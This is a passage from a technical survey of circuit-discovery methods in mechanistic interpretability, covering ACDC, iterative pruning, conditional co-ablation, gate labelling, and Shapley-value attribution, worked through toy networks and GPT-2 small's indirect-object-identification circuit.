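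The shared part is still far larger than chance would give, since two random sets of 353 edges from this graph would have about four edges in common. So ACDC does find something stable on IOI, and the most consistent edges are much the same in each run, but one can't trust a single run to identify the rest of the circuit. These results cover only one task in one small model, and the accuracy figures are averages, so they don't show whether some orders produced noticeably worse circuits than others.

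### Repeated sweeps with a fixed floor

Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, used a simpler procedure, iterative pruning, that addresses ACDC's single pass and per-step threshold. They studied how GPT-2 small continues sequences of numerals, number words and months, for example by predicting "May" after sentences that mention February, March and April.

The procedure starts with all heads and MLPs in the circuit and removes them whole, one at a time. It sweeps from the last layer to the first, testing each component by replacing its output with an average over corrupted prompts while earlier removals stay in place. If the logit difference stays at or above 80% of the intact model's, the procedure removes the component permanently. The next sweep runs from the first layer to the last, and the two directions alternate until a full sweep removes nothing.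 A similar procedure then prunes the edges between the remaining components.

The 80% floor applies to the total loss, so accumulated errors can't push the output below it. In the toy network, 80% of the output is 4.8. Testing from A to E removes A and then E, leaving B, C and D with an output of 5. The reverse order leaves A, C and D, also with an output of 5. These are the best possible circuits of three components, and ranking by independent effect missed both.

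But a fixed floor creates a new kind of order dependence, even when components don't interact. Suppose ten components each supply a tenth of the output, and the floor is 80% of the original output. The first two components tested are removed, and the other eight stay because removing any of them would take the output below the floor. A per-step threshold on an additive measure would treat all ten alike. Lan and colleagues begin with the last layer, so late components are tested while more of the allowed drop remains.

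Lan and colleagues were aware of the problem and concentrated on heads whose removal from the finished circuit lowers performance by at least 20%. If the circuit must keep at least 80% of performance, such a head usually can't be removed in any order unless a backup is available. Heads 0.1, 4.4, 7.11 and 9.1 were important by this measure in all three tasks. Lan and colleagues found several slightly different circuits with similar performance, but the important heads appeared in most of them. This agrees with the ACDC results, in which a core group of components stayed the same while the rest varied.

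The last sweep tests every remaining component against the same circuit and removes none of them, so removing any single component of the final circuit would push performance below the floor. ACDC's single sweep doesn't ensure this. Suppose removing C lowers performance by 0.6, removing D lowers it by 0.4, and removing both still lowers it by 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, a search that tests C first keeps it and then removes D. Removing C would now lower performance by only another 0.2, but the search doesn't test C again.

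### Why the result need not be the smallest circuit

Even with repeated sweeps, the circuit may be larger than necessary. Take a network with the output

$$3\max(P,\; Q\,R),$$

where P can do the job alone and Q and R can do it together. A search that tests P first removes it at no cost and then has to keep both Q and R. A search that tests Q first removes Q and then R, and keeps only P. One circuit is twice the size of the other, and no single removal can improve either of them. If the second route needed twenty components instead of two, the search could return twenty where one would do. Always removing the cheapest component first wouldn't reliably help, since all three cost nothing at the start.

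*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes two senses of "minimal". A circuit is subset-minimal if no smaller circuit inside it is faithful, and cardinally minimal if no faithful circuit in the model has fewer components. Both {P} and {Q, R} are subset-minimal, but only {P} is cardinally minimal.

A single greedy sweep with a fixed floor guarantees the weaker property if faithfulness is monotone, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. If the search kept a component because removing it would have broken the floor, removing it at the end of the sweep would still break the floor, because the circuit has only shrunk since then and a smaller circuit can't do better. Repeated sweeps with the same floor can therefore remove more components only if faithfulness is not monotone.

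In real models it often isn't. O'Neill and Bui found that the 26 heads of the IOI circuit reached a logit difference of 4.11 with all the other heads corrupted, compared with 3.55 for the full model. Lan and colleagues' results include a stranger case. Their search for a circuit that continues months returned one with 80% of the full model's performance, while the circuit they had found for numerals scored 114% on months. (They were looking for small circuits above the floor and not for the best performance.)

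Without monotonicity, greedy removal can't guarantee even subset-minimality. Let the output be

$$3 + 2P - 2Q,$$

and require the circuit to match the full network to within 0.5. The output is 3 with both components and 3 with neither. But removing P alone changes it to 1, and removing Q alone changes it to 5. Every order of testing keeps both, as does every further sweep, although removing the pair would cost nothing.

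Removing components in groups would solve this case but might hide the loss of an important one. Lan and colleagues tried a faster version for Llama-2-7B that first removed all the heads of a layer together. They noticed that gains from removing some heads could offset the damage from removing an important one. They didn't use this version for their published results.

When faithfulness is monotone, one can search for the smallest circuit directly. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* defines a blocking set as a group of components of which every faithful circuit must include at least one. It proves that a smallest set containing at least one member of every blocking set is a smallest faithful circuit. In the toy network, if the circuit must reproduce the output of 6, the smallest blocking sets are {C}, {D}, {E} and {A, B}, so a smallest faithful circuit consists of C, D, E and either A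 or B.

Both greedy circuits left out the information given by the pair {A, B} in this list. Finding all the blocking sets of a large model would be hopeless, but a partial list is still useful. Any faithful circuit must include at least one member of each set on the list, so the list gives a minimum size for the circuit. The monotonicity requirement is the weak point, because circuits often outperform the models they come from.

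### Combining several orders

The obvious remedy for order dependence is to run the search in several orders, but much depends on how the results are used. *LAWFUL* (2026) builds up a circuit by repeatedly adding whichever component helps most, then prunes that circuit in eight random orders and keeps only the smallest result. This reduces the risk of ending up with Q and R when P would be enough, but it discards the differences between the runs, which are the only evidence of redundancy.

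Taking the union of the circuits preserves that evidence. In the toy network, the union of the two greedy circuits is {A, B, C, D, E}, which includes both halves of the OR gate. Their intersection, {C, D, E}, has an output of only 3. Intersections lose exactly the components that can replace each other, so a component's absence from the intersection doesn't show that it is unimportant. Comparing the circuits may be most informative, because it shows that each one contains either A or B but never both.

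Unions also have drawbacks. In the ACDC runs on IOI, the union was 1.7 times the size of the average circuit when activations were replaced with corrupted values, and 3.2 times when they were replaced with zeros. Some of the extra edges may be real alternatives, while others may have survived only because of what the search had already removed. Adding edges can also lower performance, so a union can do worse than the circuits that went into it.

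Computing time also becomes a problem when many components can do the same job. If eleven heads were fully interchangeable, each run would keep only the last one it tested, and seeing all eleven would take about 33 randomly ordered runs on average. At several hours per run, finding a single OR gate this way takes a lot of computing. Researchers who already suspect a particular group of heads can learn more by removing that group deliberately.

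### Is the variety in the model or in the search?

Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that a language model contains many circuits for the same task and that a search method returns one of them, so they don't regard disagreement between runs as a fault to correct.

This is partly right, because renumbering the heads can change which circuit the search returns. But if two different circuits pass the same test, that is a fact about the model, regardless of how they were found. A and B are interchangeable in the toy network, so a method that always returned A would be more consistent but no more correct.

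For trained models, the best evidence comes from a search for circuits that are as different as possible. Chen, Jin and colleagues trained on/off switches for all the edges of GPT-2 small at once, with a penalty for reusing edges from an earlier circuit. For IOI, they found two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that shared only 96 edges. Each circuit scored 100% with every other edge set to zero. The researchers conclude that several mechanisms are active in normal operation, unlike backup heads, which take over only after a removal.

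Their own figures make that conclusion doubtful. Removing the first circuit from the full model lowered its accuracy to 46%, although more than 1,190 edges of the second circuit were still in place. If the second circuit were an independent mechanism, the model should have kept using it. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to both circuits, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is ablated. Either way, the two circuits aren't independent in the way parallel copies would be.

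Chen, Jin and colleagues also offer a proof that such circuits must exist. Roughly, they assume that each edge shifts the logits by a fixed amount and that these shifts add up. A large enough model then has more possible circuits than distinguishable sums, so two circuits with little overlap must have nearly the same sum. This shows only that the two circuits agree with each other. Their agreement with the full model depends on a separate assumption, that pruning changes the logits too little to alter any prediction. Readers who doubt that different circuits can be equally faithful are unlikely to accept that assumption.

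Some of the variety may arise because the test is easy to pass. Chen, Jin and colleagues intersected many of their circuits, then searched exhaustively, and found a circuit of only three edges that still scored 86.7% on IOI. It runs from the input to the first MLP, from there to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which lowers the logits of the names it attends to. With nothing reaching its query and key inputs, it presumably attends equally to every position. It would then lower the logit of the repeated name by more than that of the name that occurs once, which would be enough to choose the right name. In the intact model, the head attends mainly to "Mary" and lowers the logit of the right answer, so the three-edge circuit probably does the task differently from the intact model.

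A stricter test seems to reduce the variety. Chen, Jin and colleagues repeated the experiment with Edge Pruning, another method that learns which edges to keep. When they trained it only to get the answer right, the two least similar IOI circuits shared 6% of their combined edges. When they trained it to match the model's whole distribution of predictions, the two least similar shared 34%. In their interpretation, however, the runs look more consistent than they are, because matching the whole distribution forces the circuit to keep edges that have nothing to do with the task.

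## Testing components after a chosen group has been removed

A researcher who suspects that some components back up others can remove the suspected primary components together and then measure the effect of removing each remaining component. Each effect is conditional on the earlier removals, as in cumulative ablation, but the researcher chooses the removed group for a reason instead of letting a removal sequence determine it. The experiment needs only about as many runs as independent ablation, but its results depend on choosing the right group.

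### What the name-mover knockout changed

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads of the IOI circuit this way. After knocking out the three name movers, they again patched each head's direct path to the logits, and several heads that had barely mattered before were now the main contributors.

The knockout also changed heads outside the backup group. The negative name movers did less harm than before, and one of them, head 10.7, began to help. Gong and colleagues repeated the knockout with zero ablation and added up what each group of heads wrote directly towards the logit difference:

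| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |

The backup heads therefore supplied only about half of the compensation. The rest came from heads with other labels, presumably including the negative name movers.

The backups still matter much more as a group once the name movers are removed. Removing all eight backups from the intact model lowered the logit difference by 0.30. Removing the name movers alone lowered it by 0.28, and removing all eleven heads lowered it by 1.30, so the backups' conditional effect was 1.30 − 0.28 = 1.02.

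### Minimality and completeness

Wang and colleagues used the same idea to decide whether each head belongs in the circuit. Let $C$ be the circuit, $V$ the set of all heads and $K$ some heads inside the circuit. Write $R_K = (V \setminus C) \cup K$ for everything outside the circuit together with $K$. The minimality score of a head $v$ is

$$\left|\,Y(R_K) - Y(R_K \cup \{v\})\,\right|,$$

the size of its conditional effect when $R_K$ is already gone. A head passes if at least one $K$ that doesn't contain it gives a high score.

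A redundant head can pass this test even if removing it alone has no effect. In the toy network $3\max(A,B) + 2\,C\,D + E$, with all five components in the circuit, removing A from the intact network leaves the output at 6. If $K = \{B\}$ has already been removed, removing A lowers the output from 6 to 3, so A scores 3. A component that isn't connected to anything scores zero for every $K$.

For most of the name-moving heads in the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues chose nested sets $K$, each containing the previous set and one more head. These heads' scores therefore come from a cumulative ablation inside the circuit.

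| Head removed | Group | Logit difference before | After | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.62 | 2.26 | 0.36 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 2.26 | 1.91 | 0.35 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.91 | 2.11 | −0.20 |
| 10.10 | Backup | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.23 |
| 10.6 | Backup | 1.88 | 1.65 | 0.23 |
| 10.2 | Backup | 1.65 | 1.49 | 0.16 |
| 10.1 | Backup | 1.49 | 1.37 | 0.12 |
| 11.2 | Backup | 1.37 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
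| 9.7 | Backup | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.14 |

The sequence starts below the 3.10 implied by the circuit's faithfulness result, so the two tests probably used different samples or settings. These heads could have scored quite differently in another order. Head 9.6 passes even though removing it helped, because the score is an absolute value.

The test is lenient because a head passes if any one of its $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, possible sets $K$ works. For induction head 5.8, Wang and colleagues used the two negative name movers as $K$, although these have a different function. The threshold is also low, at about 1% of the full model's logit difference. Heads 9.0 and 11.9 scored only 0.04, just above the threshold, even with the other name movers and the negative heads removed.

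The completeness test is stricter, because the circuit must respond as the full model does whichever set $K$ of components is removed from both. The greedy search found several sets for which the 26-head circuit fails this test. One consists of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head, a mix that wouldn't result from choosing heads by function. The smaller circuit, which lacks the backup and negative name movers, did worse than the 26-head circuit when whole groups were removed, but about as badly under the greedy search. Adding the backups fixed the failure that the researchers knew to look for, but left others that they couldn't interpret.

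### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues generalized the knockout into a ranking method called conditional co-ablation (CoAx). The analyst chooses a primary set $S$, such as the three name movers. CoAx measures the effect of removing each other head $u$, first with $S$ intact and then with $S$ removed, and ranks the heads by how much the size of the effect grows between the two measurements.

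Let $z_M$ be the vector of logits after removing the set $M$. The two effects are

$$\delta_u = z_\emptyset - z_{\{u\}}, \qquad \delta_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}},$$

and the score is

$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u).$$

The size $\mathcal{E}$ of a change in the logits is

$$\mathcal{E}(\delta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i p_i\,(\delta_i - \bar\delta)^2\Big], \qquad \bar\delta = \sum_i p_i\,\delta_i,$$

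where $p_i$ is the intact model's probability for token $i$ and the average runs over prompts. This is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by how probable each token was. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the predictions unchanged, and $\mathcal{E}$ is then zero. The score doesn't require knowing the right answer.

The toy network has a single output, so the squared effect can be used as $\mathcal{E}$. With $S = \{A\}$, B's effect rises from 0 to 3, so its score is 9, and every other component scores zero. With $S = \{C\}$, D's effect falls from 2 to 0, so its score is −4. Without subtracting the intact effect, E would look like a backup, even though it is important both before and after the removal.

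Because $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of an effect and ignores its sign, it can miss a backup whose effect changes sign. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that head 11.2 switched from harming the task to helping it once the name movers were removed, but its effect on the logit difference became smaller in size. CoAx uses the whole distribution of predictions, so it may still detect such a head, but the score isn't designed to.

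Scoring $n$ candidates takes $2n + 2$ forward passes per prompt: two for each candidate, one for the intact model and one for the model without $S$. For the 141 remaining heads of GPT-2 small, that is 284 passes. With 48 prompts, a complete run took about 6 seconds on one GPU, and the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B took 6 minutes. Measuring the interaction of every candidate with each name mover separately would take twice as many passes and miss the higher-order interactions that CoAx includes.

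### Why the intact model may not be enough

Gong and colleagues proved earlier that a dormant backup and a useless component can look identical in the intact model, so no score based only on a component's own measurements in that model can always tell them apart. CoAx can distinguish them because only the backup gains an effect once the primary component is removed.

The proof doesn't cover scores that compare components with one another. Gong and colleagues tried one such score, which ranks heads by how closely the size of their output tracks the size of the name movers' output across prompts in the intact model. Ranking heads this way identified the IOI backups almost as well as CoAx did.

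### Recovering the backup heads

The table shows how well ranking the 141 heads picks out the eight backups that Wang and colleagues named. The measure is ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is chance.

| Score | State of the model | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | Intact | 0.603 |
| AtP\* (with one layer blocked at a time) | Intact | 0.665 |
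| Co-activation with the name movers | Intact | 0.93 |
| Size of effect, without subtraction | Name movers removed | 0.758 |
| AtP\*, difference between states | Both | 0.938 |
| CoAx | Both | 0.941 |
| Change in direct contribution to the logit difference | Both | 0.971 |
| Ratio of the two effect sizes | Both | 0.984 |

Comparing the two states matters more than how one measures effects, and even gradients do well when one takes the difference between them. But the high figure for CoAx is partly due to easy cases, since most of the 141 heads do very little. Its eight highest-ranked heads included four of the eight backups, and its top 20 included about six.

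These labels favour conditional scores, because Wang and colleagues chose the backups by their direct effects after the same knockout. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second reference set without removing anything. They took heads that attend to the right name and copy what they attend to, then kept the five with a weak direct contribution. On this set, CoAx reached 0.983 and single ablation 0.444. But the set puts single ablation at a disadvantage, because its heads were chosen for contributing little in the intact model. Co-activation, which does not have this disadvantage, reached 0.955.

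CoAx depends on removing the right heads. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those most similar to the name movers in depth, damage to the logit difference and overall change to the predictions. With the 16 best matches as $S$, the average ROC-AUC for the real backups fell to 0.40, slightly worse than chance, so a general response to damage can't explain the result. $S$ can be incomplete, since one name mover alone still gave 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the correct three lowered the score to 0.74.

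Another experiment bears on whether the backup heads are "dormant" in the intact model. Gong and colleagues turned down the name movers' outputs in steps. The average damage from removing a backup head rose from 0.047 in the intact model to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and finally 0.104 with the name movers fully off. The increase was nearly linear, as one would expect if the backup heads had influence all along, which is how Ahmad and colleagues explain self-repair.

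### Completing a circuit, and finding repair elsewhere

Finding backups should make a circuit more complete. To test this, Gong and colleagues measured how much a circuit $C$ loses when $S$ is removed,

$$r(C) = Y(V \setminus C) - Y\big((V \setminus C) \cup S\big),$$

and defined incompleteness as $|r(V) - r(C)|$, the difference between the full model's loss and the circuit's.

| Circuit | Incompleteness |
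|---|---|
| Without backups | 0.47 |
| Plus eight random heads | 0.50 |
| Plus the eight known backups | 0.30 |
| Plus the top eight by CoAx | 0.24 |
| Plus the top eight by effect size after removal, without subtraction | 0.18 |

The best result came from a rival score with only one known backup in its top eight. This is possible because the measure uses a single removed set, and many different groups of heads could produce the right loss for one removal. Wang and colleagues required a match for every $K$.

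Gong and colleagues reply that the rival's heads don't play the same role as the known backups. They removed the name movers together with each method's top eight heads, then compared the resulting logit difference with the one after removing the name movers and the known backups. The average distance was 0.99 for CoAx and 1.71 for the rival. This counts against the rival, but eight random heads gave 1.24, and 0.99 is large compared with the intact model's logit difference of 2.57. The evidence that CoAx's top eight heads can replace the known backups is therefore much weaker than the evidence that CoAx ranks those backups highly.

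Other circuits have no agreed list of backups, so Gong and colleagues used a different target. They removed $S$, then froze one head at its output from the intact model. Any further loss must come from preventing that head from responding to the removal. They call this loss the head's repair and compared it with the CoAx scores in twelve cases, made up of four kinds of primary set with three prompt templates each.

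The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases, but it averaged only 0.12. It was about 0.20 when $S$ was the name movers or the induction heads, 0.07 for the S-inhibition heads, and 0.03 for the duplicate-token heads. One reason may be that repair and a growing conditional effect are different things. In the toy network, removing B has a larger effect once A is gone, but B's output is 1 whether or not A is present, so freezing it has no effect.

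In eight other models, Gong and colleagues used the four strongest induction heads as $S$ and removed ten more heads chosen by each method. Removing the ten heads that CoAx chose did more damage than removing random heads in every model. But AtP\*, using only the intact model, did slightly better on average, with 6.86 times the damage of random heads compared with 6.70 for CoAx.

### Which group to remove

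CoAx doesn't find the primary set, so the analyst must already know which heads perform the task. An alternative is to remove a whole circuit and search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with circuits for distinguishing animate from inanimate things. It removed all the edges of the smallest circuit that reached a faithfulness of 0.85, then ran EAP-IG on the remaining graph. It found no strong, compact backup circuit, but notes that a more spread-out one could still exist.

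This procedure can also miss a backup if the removed group includes a component that the backup needs. Take a network with the output $A \times \max(B, B')$, and suppose the search finds the circuit {A, B}. Removing B alone shows that $B'$ can replace it, but removing A as well makes $B'$ useless, because $B'$ also needs A. The IOI circuit may well have this structure, since the backup name movers seem to read from the same S-inhibition heads as the name movers. The best group to remove is one whose members all do the same job, and choosing it requires some idea of what that job is.

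### Two contexts instead of a chosen group

Chen, Yang and colleagues avoid choosing a group by testing every edge in the two most extreme contexts, with everything else intact (noising) and with everything else corrupted (denoising). They sort the edges leading into each component into the three gates introduced earlier: an AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate (written $A_1 \vee A_2$) needs only one, and an ADDER gate sums them. Since noising recovers complete AND gates, denoising recovers complete OR gates and both recover ADDER gates, Chen and colleagues build one circuit with each method and compare them:

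| In the noising circuit | In the denoising circuit | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | AND |
| No | Yes | OR |
| Yes | Yes | ADDER |

In the toy network, the rule correctly labels C and D as AND, A and B as OR, and E as ADDER. It requires two measurements per component and no enumeration of sets.

The same idea works inside a sequential search. The earlier OR-gate experiment showed that ACDC keeps only one of two interchangeable heads. Chen and colleagues' version of ACDC adds the rise in KL divergence from corrupting an edge in the clean setting to the rise from restoring it in the corrupted setting, and removes the edge only if the sum is below the threshold. Corrupting the first OR edge it tests doesn't raise the KL divergence in the clean setting, but restoring that edge in the corrupted setting has a large effect, so the search keeps both edges.

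Optimising for a small, faithful circuit leaves out backups because the smallest such circuit needs every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate. The smallest circuit whose removal destroys the behaviour (the simpler sense of completeness) needs every OR and ADDER edge but only one from each AND gate.

Chen and colleagues tested the combined method on three tasks in GPT-2 small, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing the combined circuit damaged the model more than removing a noising circuit of the same size, so the combined circuit was more complete in the simpler sense. The two were about equally faithful. The combined method's circuits also varied less across 30 random seeds. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, the average number of edges that differed between two runs fell by about 22 for ACDC and 90 for Edge Pruning. This drop suggests that OR gates cause some of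 the order dependence described in the previous section.

The labels don't show which edges back each other up. If a component adds the outputs of two OR gates, $(A_1 \vee A_2) + (A_3 \vee A_4)$, all four inputs get the same label. Removing $A_1$ and repeating the measurements would show that $A_2$ is its backup.

### Do real connections fall into three types?

Chen and colleagues say that any circuit is a combination of AND, OR and ADDER gates. To check their edge labels on IOI, they removed one or two edges of the same type from a receiving component and measured the change in KL divergence. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER edges did clearly more. These are useful checks because the labelling rule doesn't guarantee either result. Removing one OR edge had little effect, but that follows almost directly from the edge's absence from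 the noising circuit.

Inputs to an AND gate usually came from heads with different functions. For example, induction heads needed input from both duplicate-token and previous-token heads. Inputs to an OR gate mostly came from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head.

It doesn't follow that every connection is one of the three. Consider

$$Y = 3\max(P,Q) + 2\,P\,R.$$

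The output is 5 with everything present. Removing P lowers it to 3, and restoring P alone raises it from 0 to 3. P therefore turns up in both circuits and gets the label ADDER, although it adds nothing independently: it is redundant with Q and needs R. (If the two terms belong to different receiving components, separate edges from P would get the right labels. If they meet in the same component, the rule can't separate them.)

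Measuring P in more contexts reveals the mixture. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, score a component by the gain from adding it to every possible set of others. For P the gain is 3 with nothing else present, 0 with Q, 5 with R and 2 with both. They define

- uniqueness as the smallest gain, here 0;
- redundancy as the gain alone minus the smallest gain, here 3 − 0 = 3;
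- synergy as the largest gain minus the gain alone, here 5 − 3 = 2.

A component's uniqueness, redundancy and synergy add up to its largest gain, and one component can have all three. The full calculation needs every combination of components, so Aghilar and colleagues could do it for only ten elements in the IOI experiment. They found both redundant and synergistic pairs of heads there. The uniqueness of name mover 9.6 was negative, meaning that adding it made the prediction worse in at least one context, which none of the three gates allows for.

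Another of their examples is parity, where the output is 1 if an odd number of three inputs are 1. If all three inputs start at 1 and are removed by setting them to 0, removing any one changes the output from 1 to 0. Restoring any one after all three are removed changes it from 0 to 1, so the rule gives the label ADDER, even though removing two inputs leaves the output at 1. If random values replace the removed inputs instead of zeros, a single restored input carries no information about the answer. Denoising then misses all three inputs, and the rule gives the label AND. The label for the same network can therefore depend on the ablation method.

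Some interactions are partial and fall between the gate types. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) removed features from Geneformer, a model of gene activity in cells. For features of the same biological pathway, removing two together had 74% of the sum of their separate effects, and removing three had 59%. An ADDER gate would give 100% in both cases, and a pure AND gate would give 50% and 33%. The paper calls this redundancy, but under the convention used here it is a negative interaction, because the effects overlap. With an OR gate, the joint effect would be larger than the sum.

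When effects are graded, an edge's label depends on the threshold chosen. If the noising circuit has many more edges than the denoising circuit, some ADDER edges appear only in the noising circuit and are mislabelled as AND edges. Chen and colleagues found that this error was acceptably small when both circuits had about the same number of edges, so they matched the sizes. But when two circuits are exactly the same size, the number of edges found only in the first always equals the number found only in the second. The rule would then give equal numbers of AND and OR edges whatever the model contained, so the proportions Chen and colleagues report partly reflect the matching.

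Later papers use the labels to decide which parts of a model to change. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) applies them to post-training, and *CLUE* (2025) applies them to unlearning, which aims to remove some knowledge while keeping the rest. *CLUE* treats ADDER gates as OR gates in the circuit to be forgotten and as AND gates in the circuit to be kept. This is cautious in both cases, because switching off an OR gate requires cutting every input, and keeping an AND gate on requires preserving every input. It also gives some protection against mistakes like the one with P, because an edge wrongly labelled ADDER is still cut along with its possible backups.

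## Averaging a component's effect over many removal orders

To test a component after other removals, researchers must choose which components to remove first. Chen, Jin and colleagues showed how much ACDC's circuits depend on the order of removal, even though nobody has a reason to prefer the order used. The Shapley value avoids this choice by averaging a component's cumulative effect over every possible order. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members.

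### The Shapley value

Let $n$ be the number of components in $V$. For an order $\pi$, let $P_i^\pi$ be the set of components removed before $i$. The Shapley value of $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[Y(P_i^\pi) - Y(P_i^\pi \cup \{i\})\Big].$$

Many orders put the same set $S$ before $i$. If $S$ has $s$ members, they can come first in $s!$ sequences and the remaining components can follow in $(n-s-1)!$, so the same average is

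$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq V \setminus \{i\}} \frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!}\Big[Y(S) - Y(S \cup \{i\})\Big].$$

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives both forms in terms of adding components rather than removing them. The direction doesn't matter, because reversing an order of additions gives an order of removals.

In the toy network $3\max(A,B) + 2\,C\,D + E$, removing A lowers the output by 3 if B is already gone and by 0 otherwise. B is removed before A in half of the orders, so A's Shapley value is 1.5, and so is B's. Removing C lowers the output by 2 if D is still there and by 0 otherwise, so C and D get 1 each. Removing E always lowers it by 1, so E's value is 1. The five values add up to 6 because the drops in every order add up to 6.

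Four properties (axioms) together single out the Shapley value:

- The scores add up to the loss from removing everything.
- A component that never changes the output scores zero.
- Two components with the same effect in every context get the same score.
- If the output measure is a sum of two measures, each component's score is the sum of its scores on the two.

Cumulative ablation in one fixed order lacks only the third property, since it assigns A and B effects of 0 and 3. Independent effects lack only the first.

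The axioms don't specify the ablation method, so zero, mean and resample ablation can give different Shapley values. Sundararajan and Najmi found that the versions of the Shapley value used to explain predictions differed so much that, in their view, the uniqueness result lost its meaning.

### The Banzhaf value, and a way to see both

The Banzhaf value gives every subset the same weight:

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}\sum_{S \subseteq V \setminus \{i\}}\Big[Y(S) - Y(S \cup \{i\})\Big].$$

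To compare the two, suppose we remove each of the other components with probability $p$, and let $E_i(p)$ be the average loss from then removing $i$. At $p=0$ this is the independent effect, and at $p=1$ it is the effect of restoring $i$ alone. At $p=\tfrac12$ every subset is equally likely, which gives the Banzhaf value. The Shapley value is the average over all $p$:

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 E_i(p)\,dp.$$

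(To see why, give each component a random removal time between 0 and 1. This produces a random order, and if $i$ goes at time $p$, each of the others has already gone with probability $p$.)

| Component | $E_i(p)$ | $p=0$ | Banzhaf ($p=\tfrac12$) | $p=1$ | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | $3p$ | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| C, D | $2(1-p)$ | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley and Banzhaf values agree here because the toy network has only pairwise interactions. They differ if the first term is $3\max(A,B,F)$, which gives $E_A(p) = 3p^2$. The Shapley value of A is then 1, and its Banzhaf value is 0.75. The Banzhaf values of the three components add up to 2.25, although removing all three lowers the term by 3.

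The Shapley and Banzhaf values use very different weights in a large model. For a head in GPT-2 small, the Shapley value gives equal weight to each possible number of other heads removed, from 0 to 143, so the head's effect in the intact model gets a weight of 1/144. The Banzhaf value puts about 95% of its weight on models with 60 to 83 of the other heads removed.

### How the average divides an interaction

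An interaction goes to whichever member is removed last, and in a random order each member of a set $T$ is equally likely to be last, so

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{I(T)}{|T|}.$$

Game theorists call the interactions Harsanyi dividends. *Diagnosing the Compositional Knowledge of Vision Language Models from a Game-Theoretic View* (2024) states this equal division as a theorem. The Banzhaf value replaces the weight $1/|T|$ with $1/2^{|T|-1}$, which halves with each extra member of $T$.

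Equal division removes order dependence, but the score no longer shows the relation between components that caused it. If we lower the coefficient on $\max(A,B)$ from 3 to 2, all five components have a Shapley value of 1, even though A and B are redundant, C and D work only together, and E works alone. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes that individual Shapley values can't reveal synergy or redundancy, and describes extensions that also report interactions up to a chosen size.

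A remedy that takes less computation is to keep the individual measurements. A's effect rises as more components are removed, C's falls and E's stays the same. Estimating Shapley values from random removal orders already produces the data needed to plot these trends, but averaging discards it.

Equal division also affects which components a ranking selects. The table compares two uses of the scores in the original toy network, with ties broken alphabetically.

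| $k$ | Output with only the top $k$, by independent effect | By Shapley value | Output without the top $k$, by independent effect | By Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

From $k=2$ on, removing the top components does more damage under the Shapley ranking, because it removes A together with its backup, B. The ranking is less suitable for building a small circuit, since it includes both A and B when one would do. With many copies, it may instead leave all of them out, because eleven interchangeable heads, for example, would each get only an eleventh of their joint contribution.

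### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, made the method practical for large image classifiers. They treated filters as the components, which are the units of a convolutional network that each respond to one visual pattern. Their main model, Inception-v3, has 17,216 filters. They removed a filter by fixing its output at its average over a set of images, and did not retrain the network afterwards.

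1. Draw a random order of all the filters. Remove them one at a time and record each drop in accuracy. This gives one sample of every filter's cumulative effect, and the average over many orders is an unbiased estimate of the Shapley value.
2. Stop early. Once accuracy falls below a threshold, treat the network as dead and record zero for all the filters still to come. This saves nearly a factor of ten.
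3. Spend samples where they matter. Keep a confidence interval for each filter's value, and continue sampling only those filters whose interval contains the 100th largest estimate. When no such filter is left, the top 100 are settled. This is a multi-armed bandit method, named after the problem of choosing which slot machine to play next, and it saves about another factor of ten.

On a smaller network with 2,976 filters, plain sampling needed about 100,000 samples per filter, while the bandit version usually needed fewer than 10,000. The two methods' scores had a rank correlation of 0.988.

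Removing the ten highest-scoring filters lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing twenty lowered it to 8%. Removing twenty random filters did not change accuracy. When filters were ranked instead by neuron conductance, which extends integrated gradients to neurons, it took about twice as many removals to bring accuracy down to chance.

Ghorbani and Zou used Shapley values to score filters for their role in recognising one class of image, such as zebras, and compared these scores with each filter's independent effect, measured by removing it alone from the intact network. In the four classes they present, removing the filters with the highest Shapley values damaged recognition more than removing those with the largest independent effects. We would expect this from the toy network, but the experiment tests only the use for which Shapley values are best suited.

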